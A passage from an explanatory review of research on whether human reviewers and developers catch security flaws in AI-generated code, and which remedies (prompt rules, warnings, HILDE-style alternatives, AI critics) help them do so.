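Reviewers commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that no human reviewed grew ninefold. Reviewers who approved a pull request without comment may still have read the code, since sound code may need no comment. But a reviewer who finds a flaw will usually comment on it, so most of the flaws that people caught in review were probably in the pull requests that received comments.

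He and colleagues also found that pull requests labelled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review than others by the same author in the same month. Human review seems to have become rarer for all code, including code that people wrote themselves.

Automated review partly filled the gap, as the share of pull requests it covered rose from about 19% to 84%. The number of flaws it caught is unknown. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) separately tested review agents on 265 changes with known flaws. The agents found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws, depending on the model.

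The decline at this company may not be typical. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at public projects from 224 organizations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with such signs. This gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. For "fleet operators", whose work showed much stronger signs of automation, the rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, and later fell below 30%. Among projects active throughout the period, it fell only to 40%.

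Other GitHub data are also mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people produced with AI closed without an explicit review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that projects merged agents' pull requests faster than human ones on average, but that pull requests from four of the five agents drew more comments than human ones.

### Why a flat revert rate says little about security

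In a study by He and colleagues, merged changes were not reverted (undone) more often as human review declined, and the share of pull requests that were merged fell only gradually, from 91% to 85%. They take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but acknowledge that both measures miss defects and incidents.

The measures miss nearly all security flaws. Developers revert a change when somebody notices that it broke something. The invoice function breaks nothing, and customers who download their own invoices have no reason to complain. Even if someone discovers a flaw like this, perhaps a year later, the team will probably add the missing check and keep the feature.

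The revert rate can barely change even when reviewers miss many more security flaws. In a hypothetical example, a team reverts 30 of every 1,000 merged changes because of ordinary faults. Its reviewers used to miss 10 security flaws per 1,000 changes, and now they miss 30. If someone discovers 5% of the flaws within three months, and the team reverts half of those changes, the revert rate rises from 3.025% to 3.075%. The number of missed flaws has tripled, but the rise is too small to notice in a chart of reverts. The merge rate is no better as a measure of security, because a team could merge every change without reading any code.

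Kraishan's data suggest the same conclusion. He searched the added code for patterns that often indicate a flaw, such as a password written into the program, and looked for signs that the change was reverted within 90 days of merging.

| Author | Pull requests with a suspicious pattern | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.6% | 11.5% |
| OpenAI Codex | 2.5% | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 9.5% | 10.5% |

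Claude Code's pull requests had a suspicious pattern about twice as often as human ones, but projects reverted them at about the same rate. The samples are small (241 Claude Code pull requests for the pattern comparison and 267 for the revert comparison), and larger changes contain more code that could match a pattern. The revert count is also rough, because it includes any revert that touched the same main file.

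Across all five agents, 2.9% of pull requests had a suspicious pattern, a lower share than for pull requests written by people. This is mildly good news about obvious mistakes, especially passwords left in code. But a pattern search would miss the flaw in the invoice function, because that flaw is a missing line.

### Changes meant to improve security

Two teams used AIDev, the dataset Kraishan also used, to study how GitHub projects treated agents' security-related pull requests. Both studies define these as pull requests meant to improve security, such as a repair or a new sign-in check, though they may contain flaws of their own.

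Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, identified 1,293 security pull requests by agents. Projects had merged 61.5% of those that had closed, compared with 77.3% of agents' other pull requests and 79.2% of human security pull requests from the same projects. The agents' security pull requests also got more comments than their other ones (an average of 2.5 against 1.0) and took longer to close (a median of 3.9 hours against less than 7 minutes). Some developers may have read the code in the other pull requests before they were opened, but 7 minutes leaves little time for anyone else to review it.

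Siddiq and colleagues interpret these differences as closer scrutiny of security changes. But most of the difference in merge rates between agents' security changes and their other changes comes from size, which the researchers measured by the length of the pull request's description. Projects merged about 85% of both kinds when the description was short or medium. When it was long, they merged 53.4% of security changes and 60.2% of other changes. The comparison with human security pull requests doesn't adjust for size.

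A lower merge rate also doesn't prove that reviewers picked out the flawed changes. Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, come closer to testing this. They selected 675 pull requests from the same data and ran the static analyser Semgrep on each project before and after the change. In 104 cases, the change triggered at least one new alert. The counts below are calculated from their published percentages and exclude pull requests that were still open.

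| | Merged | Rejected | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Semgrep alert | 51 | 29 | 36% |
| No new alert | 303 | 190 | 39% |

If Semgrep's alerts marked real flaws, the hit rate (H) would be 36% and the false-alarm rate (F) would be 39%, which gives a d′ of about −0.1. The projects' decisions were unrelated to whether Semgrep raised an alert.

Fewer than 51 real flaws may have got past reviewers, because many of the alerts may be harmless. Unreliable alerts also push the measured d′ towards zero, however good the reviewers are. Projects also rejected pull requests for reasons other than security, including missing tests and inactivity. Still, the table shows no sign that review separated the safer changes from the riskier ones, even when security was the purpose of the work.

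### Counting released vulnerabilities

Georgia Tech's SSLab uses its *Vibe Security Radar* to track flaws in released software that it attributes to AI coding tools. By 24 March 2026, the radar listed 78 published vulnerabilities since May 2025, 43 of them rated critical or high. One, attributed to Claude Code, let someone who hadn't signed in to a program called MyTube gain administrator rights by registering a passkey. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* gives monthly counts of 6 in January, 15 in February and at least 35 in March.

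According to Georgia Tech SSLab's *About Vibe Security Radar*, the team collects public security advisories and looks for the change that fixed each flaw. It then uses git blame to identify the earlier change that last touched the faulty lines. If that change has a signature from one of 40 AI tools, such as a line naming the tool as co-author, the team uses a language model to assess whether the change introduced the flaw.

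The count leaves out tools that leave no signature, signatures that developers delete, software whose code isn't public, and flaws that nobody has discovered yet. The team found a fix for only 24% of the 46,831 advisories it scanned and can't trace the rest.

Other errors make the count too high. An agent that only reformats an old line can become the last to have changed it, and the language model may not detect this. A signature shows that a tool took part in a change, but a person may have written the faulty line. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* describes its numbers as "a strict lower bound" but also warns that they may contain errors. The numbers are probably well below the true total, but the bound isn't strict because some attributions may be false.

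The count also lacks a human baseline. The 78 vulnerabilities are about 0.7% of the roughly 11,200 advisories with a fix. That would make AI code look safer than human code if AI tools had written 5% of the code those advisories cover, but much less safe if they had written 0.1%. Nobody knows the share, and much of the code is older than the tools. The rise from January to March could come from worse code, but also from more use of agents, more visible signatures or more people looking for flaws. A fair comparison would count vulnerabilities per change for human and AI changes of the same age from the same projects.

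### How far experiments on short suggestions apply

The evidence on missing knowledge probably applies to changes written by agents with little adjustment. Someone who doesn't know that two dots in a path lead up a directory won't see the problem in a pull request either. The code review experiments by Braz and colleagues are the closest match, since their reviewers also judged finished changes they hadn't written. Most reviewers of the holiday price calculation overlooked a missing check much like the one in the invoice function. Those changes were short, so reviewers of a 500-line pull request could miss even more.

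Acceptance rates for single suggestions are harder to apply to whole changes. The developers who kept most of the planted flaws from a code-writing tool had no colleague or automated reviewer checking their code. A pull request may have both, which should catch more flaws. But the human reviewer also has more code to read, hasn't worked through the problem herself, sees a change that already passes its tests, and may miss a larger share of the flaws as they become rarer. The existing data can't show which effect is larger.

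These studies of agents provide no evidence on overconfidence, because none asked reviewers how secure they thought the merged code was. A reviewer who approves a change without comment may be sure the code is safe, may have doubts but no time to pursue them, or may assume that the automated reviewer has dealt with security.

Nobody seems to have planted the same flaw in a short and a long agent-written change, shown each version to different reviewers, and asked whether they would accept it and how confident they were. If reviewers of the long version caught the flaw less often but were just as confident, that would suggest larger changes make reviewers more overconfident. If their confidence also fell, they would at least be aware of the added risk.

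## What helps developers catch flaws before acceptance

Researchers usually test remedies by counting the flaws in a model's output. Fewer have tried a remedy on developers and counted the flawed suggestions they accepted. A better prompt lowers the chance that a suggestion is flawed, while a warning or a second opinion lowers the chance that a developer accepts a flawed suggestion. A warning or second opinion can do this by making the developer more suspicious of every suggestion or by helping her tell flawed code from sound code.

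### Asking for security in more detail

Developers seldom ask for security, so the simplest remedy is to include it in the request. In the password experiment by Yardim and colleagues, freelancers submitted much better work when one sentence in the task description asked for security. Adding the word "secure" to a prompt seems to improve a model's output less. *Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Gemini on infrastructure as code, the scripts that set up servers. Both models wrote fully secure scripts in 7% of scenarios without the word and in at most 19% with it.

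Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Secure LLM Code*, tried more exact wording. They had five assistants build a small website where people register and sign in, using four prompts:

- The basic prompt described only the pages.
- The second prompt asked for a "secure and clean" system.
- The third added about a page of rules from the US government's standard for passwords and sign-in, NIST SP 800-63B.
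- The fourth gave the assistant those rules again, asked it to list which ones its earlier code met, partly met or missed, and told it to fix the gaps.

The researchers then read the programs and attacked them. The table counts how many of the five assistants included each protection.

| Protection | Basic | "Secure" | NIST rules | Review against the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries with placeholders | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
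| Lockout after repeated failed sign-ins | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Sign-out after inactivity | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Defence against cross-site request forgery | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Content security policy | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The NIST rules given to the assistants didn't mention protection against request forgery or a content security policy, which tells the browser which scripts a page may run. Some assistants added these protections anyway, but the review step didn't add either one to any program that lacked it. Asking a model to compare its code with a list is therefore a good way to get what is on the list, but a much weaker test of whether the model would find a problem unaided. When Mousavi and colleagues asked Copilot for a review without giving it a list, it improved the TLS code but left most of the OAuth flaws.

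Singh and colleagues conclude that the review step is "strictly required", which is too strong. Most of the improvement came from supplying the rules. For lockouts and sign-outs, the review step made a difference for one of the five assistants. The table has one result for each combination of assistant and prompt, so a second run might have come out differently.

A developer who didn't think of security won't paste in a government standard, but a team can keep a file of standing instructions that the assistant reads with every request. OpenSSF (2025), an industry group for open-source security, has published a guide to writing such a file. For Python, for example, it recommends running system commands with the setting `shell=False`, which keeps a user's text from reaching the command interpreter. Singh and colleagues' results suggest that specific instructions like this will work better than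 a general instruction to be secure. One person who knows which security rules to include can write the file, and everyone else benefits without having to remember them.

### Asking the model to review its own code

Models can often identify flaws in code they have just written. Morkonda and colleagues found generated code with the comment "This is HIGHLY insecure in a real application!" next to the flaw. In such cases, a second prompt can bring out knowledge that the first one didn't.

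A second prompt doesn't help when the model's knowledge is wrong. For *Time to Separate from StackOverflow and Match with ChatGPT for Encryption* (2024), researchers gave ChatGPT 100 encryption questions from a programmers' forum, and 58 of the answers had security problems. The researchers then pointed to each insecure line and asked ChatGPT to evaluate its security. 32 answers remained insecure, mostly because ChatGPT classified CBC, an older encryption mode that doesn't detect tampering, as secure.

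This test was easier than a developer's task because the researchers already knew which lines were flawed and could ask about them directly. A developer who can't see the flaw has to ask about the whole program. The model is also a poor choice to review its own code. If it wrote a flaw because it treats CBC encryption as safe, it will probably approve the flaw for the same reason.

Self-review also requires extra model calls, which a developer could instead use to generate several programs and keep the highest-ranked one, a method called best-of-n. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve generated code and found that few compare techniques using equal compute. It then made such a comparison, allowing each technique four, eight or sixteen calls. Best-of-n, with a ranking based partly on a static analyser, matched or beat each of several techniques, including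 self-refinement and a separate reviewer agent, in at least 13 of 16 comparisons. The comparisons covered code complexity, assessments by two model judges, and two security benchmarks, none of which the ranking was designed to improve.

Kadam also ran 66 published techniques on one model, Gemma 4 31B. By point estimate, 51 of them improved their main target compared with a single attempt. Only one clearly beat best-of-n, which picks the best of several attempts, and 22 did clearly worse. With 66 techniques, one or two would appear to win by luck even if none were better. Much of the improvement that studies credit to self-review may therefore come from having several attempts.

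This doesn't quite settle the question of self-review, because the best-of-n ranking uses a static analyser, which provides information that a model rereading its own code doesn't have. The work also has a single author, who used language models to help screen the studies but reviewed their decisions.

Giving the model an analyser's report can reduce alerts without making the code much safer. In Kadam's tests, repeatedly feeding the report back beat best-of-n only on the analyser's own count of issues, and a model judge rated the resulting code lower. More generally, security techniques reduced alerts far more often than they increased the share of code that was both working and secure. A developer who sees the alerts disappear could become more confident even though the code is about as dangerous as before.

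### Warning developers about a suggestion

A warning is meant to change how developers respond to a suggestion, without changing the suggestion itself. Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025) tested this in *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior*, where 76 freelance developers had to write code that stores passwords. In three of the four conditions, participants had a ChatGPT-like assistant that the researchers had rigged to suggest the insecure MD5. The study covered three interventions: prompts to think about security, warnings that the AI's suggestion was insecure, and password guidelines from NIST and from OWASP, a software security non-profit.

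All three interventions made participants more aware of security. But 32% of the people who learned the AI's recommendation was insecure still accepted a weak implementation. They thought it was secure, and many were confident in their choice.

The abstract gives only this acceptance rate, not one for each of the four conditions, so it doesn't show which intervention worked best or how many acceptances the warnings prevented. The warning prevented 60% of acceptances if 80% of people would have accepted MD5 without it, but only 20% if 40% would have. The rate is also imprecise. If a quarter of the participants were warned, 32% is six people, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 54%.

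Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that developers accept flaws only because nobody alerts them, since these people had an alert about the specific suggestion they were considering. In the code review experiments, telling people to look for security problems helped a great deal, but it didn't help those who didn't know that MD5 is unsafe. A warning that doesn't identify the problem leaves the developer to find it, and someone who believes that any hash protects a password will conclude that the warning doesn't apply.

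The experiment also tested warnings under favourable conditions, because the team knew the suggestion was insecure. Real assistants give warnings much less reliably. In the infrastructure tests, 75% of ChatGPT's scripts had a security problem and no warning, while 17% had a problem and a warning. For Gemini, the figures were 56% and 37%. If none of the secure scripts had warnings, about 90% of each model's scripts without a warning were insecure. A developer who had come to expect warnings could easily assume that a script without one was secure.

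Many of the security warnings that assistants give are vague. *Do LLMs Consider Security?* (2025) examined real conversations between developers and ChatGPT and found 69 in which ChatGPT raised security unprompted. Most of these contained only broad remarks, such as "always keep the user's privacy and security in mind". In 14 of the 69, the user then asked more about security. One did so after ChatGPT recommended prepared statements to prevent SQL injection, and ChatGPT rewrote the code to use them. Others may have acted on the advice without replying.

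General campaigns to make developers worry more look even less promising. In a survey of about 200 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 64% were very or extremely concerned about insecure generated code, but those who were more aware of the risks didn't approve agents' actions more carefully. For six of seven types of action, developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving without close review more often than other developers did. Heavy users of agents may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions, though the researchers tried to adjust for this. A survey also can't show what a campaign would do.

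### Highlighting the code the model is unsure of

Warnings would be more useful if they pointed to the flawed line. Language models seem to offer a way to do this, because they assign a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) as they write. A tool could highlight the improbable tokens.

The developer needs to know whether the code has to change, but the model's probability only measures how likely a piece of text is to come next. The invented example below shows how much these can differ. Entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty, is −Σ p log₂ p over the options. It is 0 when the model has only one option and 1 when it has two equally likely options.

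| Next token | Model's probabilities | Entropy | Matters for security? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the database connection | `conn` 50%, `db` 50% | 1.0 | No |
| Function that hashes the password | `sha256` 95%, `scrypt` 5% | 0.29 | Yes |

A tool that highlights high-entropy tokens, where the model is uncertain, could mark a harmless name and leave an unsafe hash unmarked. This is because a model will repeat, with high probability, insecure habits that are common in public code.

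*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared two kinds of highlighting with no highlighting in a study of 30 programmers. One kind marked the tokens with the lowest probability. The other marked the tokens that a separate model predicted a programmer was most likely to edit. Programmers finished faster and made more targeted edits when the tool highlighted predicted edits. Highlighting by probability was no better than no highlighting, according to a summary in *HILDE* (Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues, 2025).

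The experiment tested whether code was correct in general, so its result may not carry over to security. Programmers may be unlikely to edit a token even when it needs editing. In the experiments on planted flaws, most developers with the writing tool kept the insecure code. A model trained on edits like theirs would predict that programmers would leave those lines alone, and so wouldn't highlight them.

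### Showing what else the model could have written

HILDE, the tool that Anaya González and colleagues built, tries to get round this by judging how much each choice matters. It works inside a code editor, in several steps:

1. The main model writes a completion, and HILDE records the other tokens it considered at each point.
2. For each alternative, the main model continues to the end of the line, so that there is something to compare.
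3. A second, smaller model describes how each alternative differs from the original, classes the difference as significant, minor or incorrect, and scores its importance.
4. HILDE raises the uncertainty of points where an alternative would make a significant difference, and highlights a handful of them in red.
5. The developer can open a highlighted point, read the alternatives with their explanations, and pick one. HILDE then rewrites the code that follows.

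For a line that hashes a password, the developer might see these two options:

```python
hashlib.sha256(password.encode()).hexdigest()
hashlib.scrypt(password.encode(), salt=b'salt', n=16384, r=8, p=1)
```

The model wrote the first line. HILDE explains that the second makes passwords much harder to guess because it needs a lot of memory. But it also uses the same salt for every user, so the developer must choose an alternative to the shared salt before the code is safe.

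The team tested HILDE with 18 people, 16 of them students. Each did two short tasks with HILDE and two with an ordinary assistant that used the same main model and could show up to five complete alternatives. The researchers asked participants to submit code they would be comfortable publishing, but didn't tell them to focus on security. Participants rated their security knowledge at 2.1 out of 5 on average.

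| | HILDE | Ordinary assistant | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of vulnerabilities | 2.67 | 3.89 | 0.01 |
| Share of the 42 deliberate repairs | 71% | 29% | |
| Average time before accepting a suggestion | 76 seconds | 36 seconds | < 0.001 |
| Average time per task | 8.6 minutes | 6.6 minutes | 0.053 |
| Confidence that the solution is correct | 4.4 | 4.5 | 0.8 |

HILDE reduced vulnerabilities by 31% and added about two minutes per task. If the averages cover both tasks, that is roughly three minutes for each flaw avoided, which is less time than it takes to repair one after release. Everyday code would require more time per flaw avoided, since the team chose tasks and prompts that were likely to produce flaws. Participants also said they would prefer the ordinary assistant for simple work, and one found that the extra options interfered with their own thinking.

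The ordinary assistant's alternatives may have done some harm. On the password task, it offered only unsalted SHA-256, and all the solutions written with it were insecure. Several participants took the repetition of a pattern across alternatives as a sign that it was correct, and one called such a pattern "the only true way to do this". Five versions from one model can all share the same flaws, so their agreement is weak evidence that the code is secure.

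HILDE's results on a directory task like the one at Stanford show where the method stops working. Many participants with HILDE chose the first of these two functions, and none chose the second:

```python
os.path.abspath(path)    # resolves ".." but ignores symbolic links
os.path.realpath(path)   # resolves ".." and symbolic links
```

The first function does not prevent the symlink attack, but choosing the best option on a list can make a partial fix feel complete. One person fixed the whole problem using the ordinary assistant and the documentation.

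Anaya González and colleagues write that participants judged their solutions more accurately with HILDE, but this is true only in the sense that the code improved while confidence stayed the same. Participants were still very confident in code that had more than two vulnerabilities on average, although they were asked about correctness in general and may not have been thinking about security. One participant wanted to lower an earlier confidence rating after HILDE revealed what the first two solutions probably lacked. The paper also states that people trusted generated code more with HILDE, which contradicts the averages it reports, 3.39 with HILDE and 3.72 without.

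The experiment can't separate the effects of the highlighting, the alternatives and the explanations. The explanations probably mattered a lot, since the researchers had tuned the tool slightly towards security and the participants knew little about security. If so, a warning that names a safer function and explains why it is safer might provide much of the same benefit.

### AI reviewers that work with people

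A separate model can also review code and leave the decision to a person. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained models to critique generated code. On code with naturally occurring mistakes, evaluators preferred the models' critiques to people's in 63% of cases, and the models caught more bugs than contractors paid to review the code. The models also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with a model caught about as many bugs as models alone and reported fewer false ones.

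The person kept the critic's hits and removed some of its false alarms, so the team had a higher d′ than the critic, meaning it was better at distinguishing flawed code from sound code. For a developer, the more important comparison is with her own unaided review. A team that catches more bugs than she does but also rejects more sound code may only be more inclined to reject code, without being better at identifying flaws. The experiment also used general bugs, and a contractor who can tell that a reported crash is imaginary may not be able to do the same for a reported security flaw.

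False alarms affect whether developers keep heeding a tool's warnings. GPT-5.5, used as a judge in the tests described earlier, flagged 91% of flawed snippets and 76% of sound ones. Suppose it reviews 100 suggestions, of which 40 are flawed. It flags about 36 flawed ones and 46 sound ones, so an alert raises the chance of a flaw only from 40% to 44%. A developer who investigated those alerts would soon learn to dismiss them. The absence of an alert would be more informative, because about 20% of unflagged suggestions are flawed, half the original rate.

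A developer who uses a more selective reviewer may stop looking for flaws herself. The review agents tested on 265 flawed changes found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws. Suppose a developer finds 60% by herself, she and the agent miss flaws independently, and she acts on all of its correct alerts. Together they would catch 73% of the flaws with the weakest agent and about 91% with the strongest. If she stopped looking and relied on the weakest agent, she would catch only 32.5%, fewer than she finds alone.

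| Agent finds | Developer alone | Both, if she reads as carefully as before | Both, if she reads only the alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32.5% | 60% | 73% | 32.5% |
| 78.1% | 60% | 91% | 78.1% |

If she stops reading, the weaker agent makes her worse off than having no agent. The stronger one still helps, but much less than it could. Real developers will fall between the last two columns. People in the flight simulator experiment relied on the monitor, which is a reason to expect developers' attention to drop.

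To find out which effect is larger, researchers could give reviewers a mix of sound and flawed changes, with an AI reviewer that comments on some flaws and misses others. A control group would review the same changes without AI. If the group with AI caught fewer of the flaws that the AI missed, they would be relying on it too much. If they also rejected more sound code, but only where the AI had raised a false alarm, the experiment could measure how often reviewers repeat the AI's mistakes. Reviewers should also rate how secure the accepted code is, since an extra check that finds nothing could raise their confidence whether or not the check is reliable.

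### Matching remedies to failures

A remedy helps most when it addresses the reason the developer accepted the flaw. Some remedies address more than one reason, so the table lists each under the reason for which its evidence is strongest.

| Failure | Remedy | Result | What it leaves uncaught | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No request for security | Security sentence in the task | Many more freelancers hashed passwords | Weak or outdated methods | Yardim and colleagues |
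| No request for security | The word "secure" in the prompt | Fully secure scripts rose from 7% to at most 19% | Most flaws | *Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?* |
| No request for security | Detailed rules in the prompt | Lockout in 4 of 5 programs, up from 0 | Often, whatever the rules omit | Singh and colleagues |
| Ready acceptance | Telling reviewers to look for security | Detection rose from 12% to 54% | Flaws they can't recognize | Braz and colleagues |
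| Ready acceptance | Warning about the suggestion | 32% of those warned still accepted weak code | People who think the code is safe anyway | Naiakshina and colleagues |
| Inability to see the flaw | Alternatives with explanations | 31% fewer vulnerabilities | Fixes the developer isn't shown or doesn't choose | Anaya González and colleagues |
| Inability to see the flaw | Highlighting likely edits | Faster work and more targeted edits, not tested on security | Probably flaws that programmers rarely fix | Vasconcelos and colleagues |
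| Inability to see the flaw | Asking the model about flawed lines | Insecure answers fell from 58 to 32 of 100 | Mistakes the model believes are safe | *Time to Separate from StackOverflow and Match with ChatGPT for Encryption* |
| Inability to see the flaw | AI critic working with a person | As many bugs caught as by the critic alone, fewer invented | Flaws that both miss | McAleese and colleagues |
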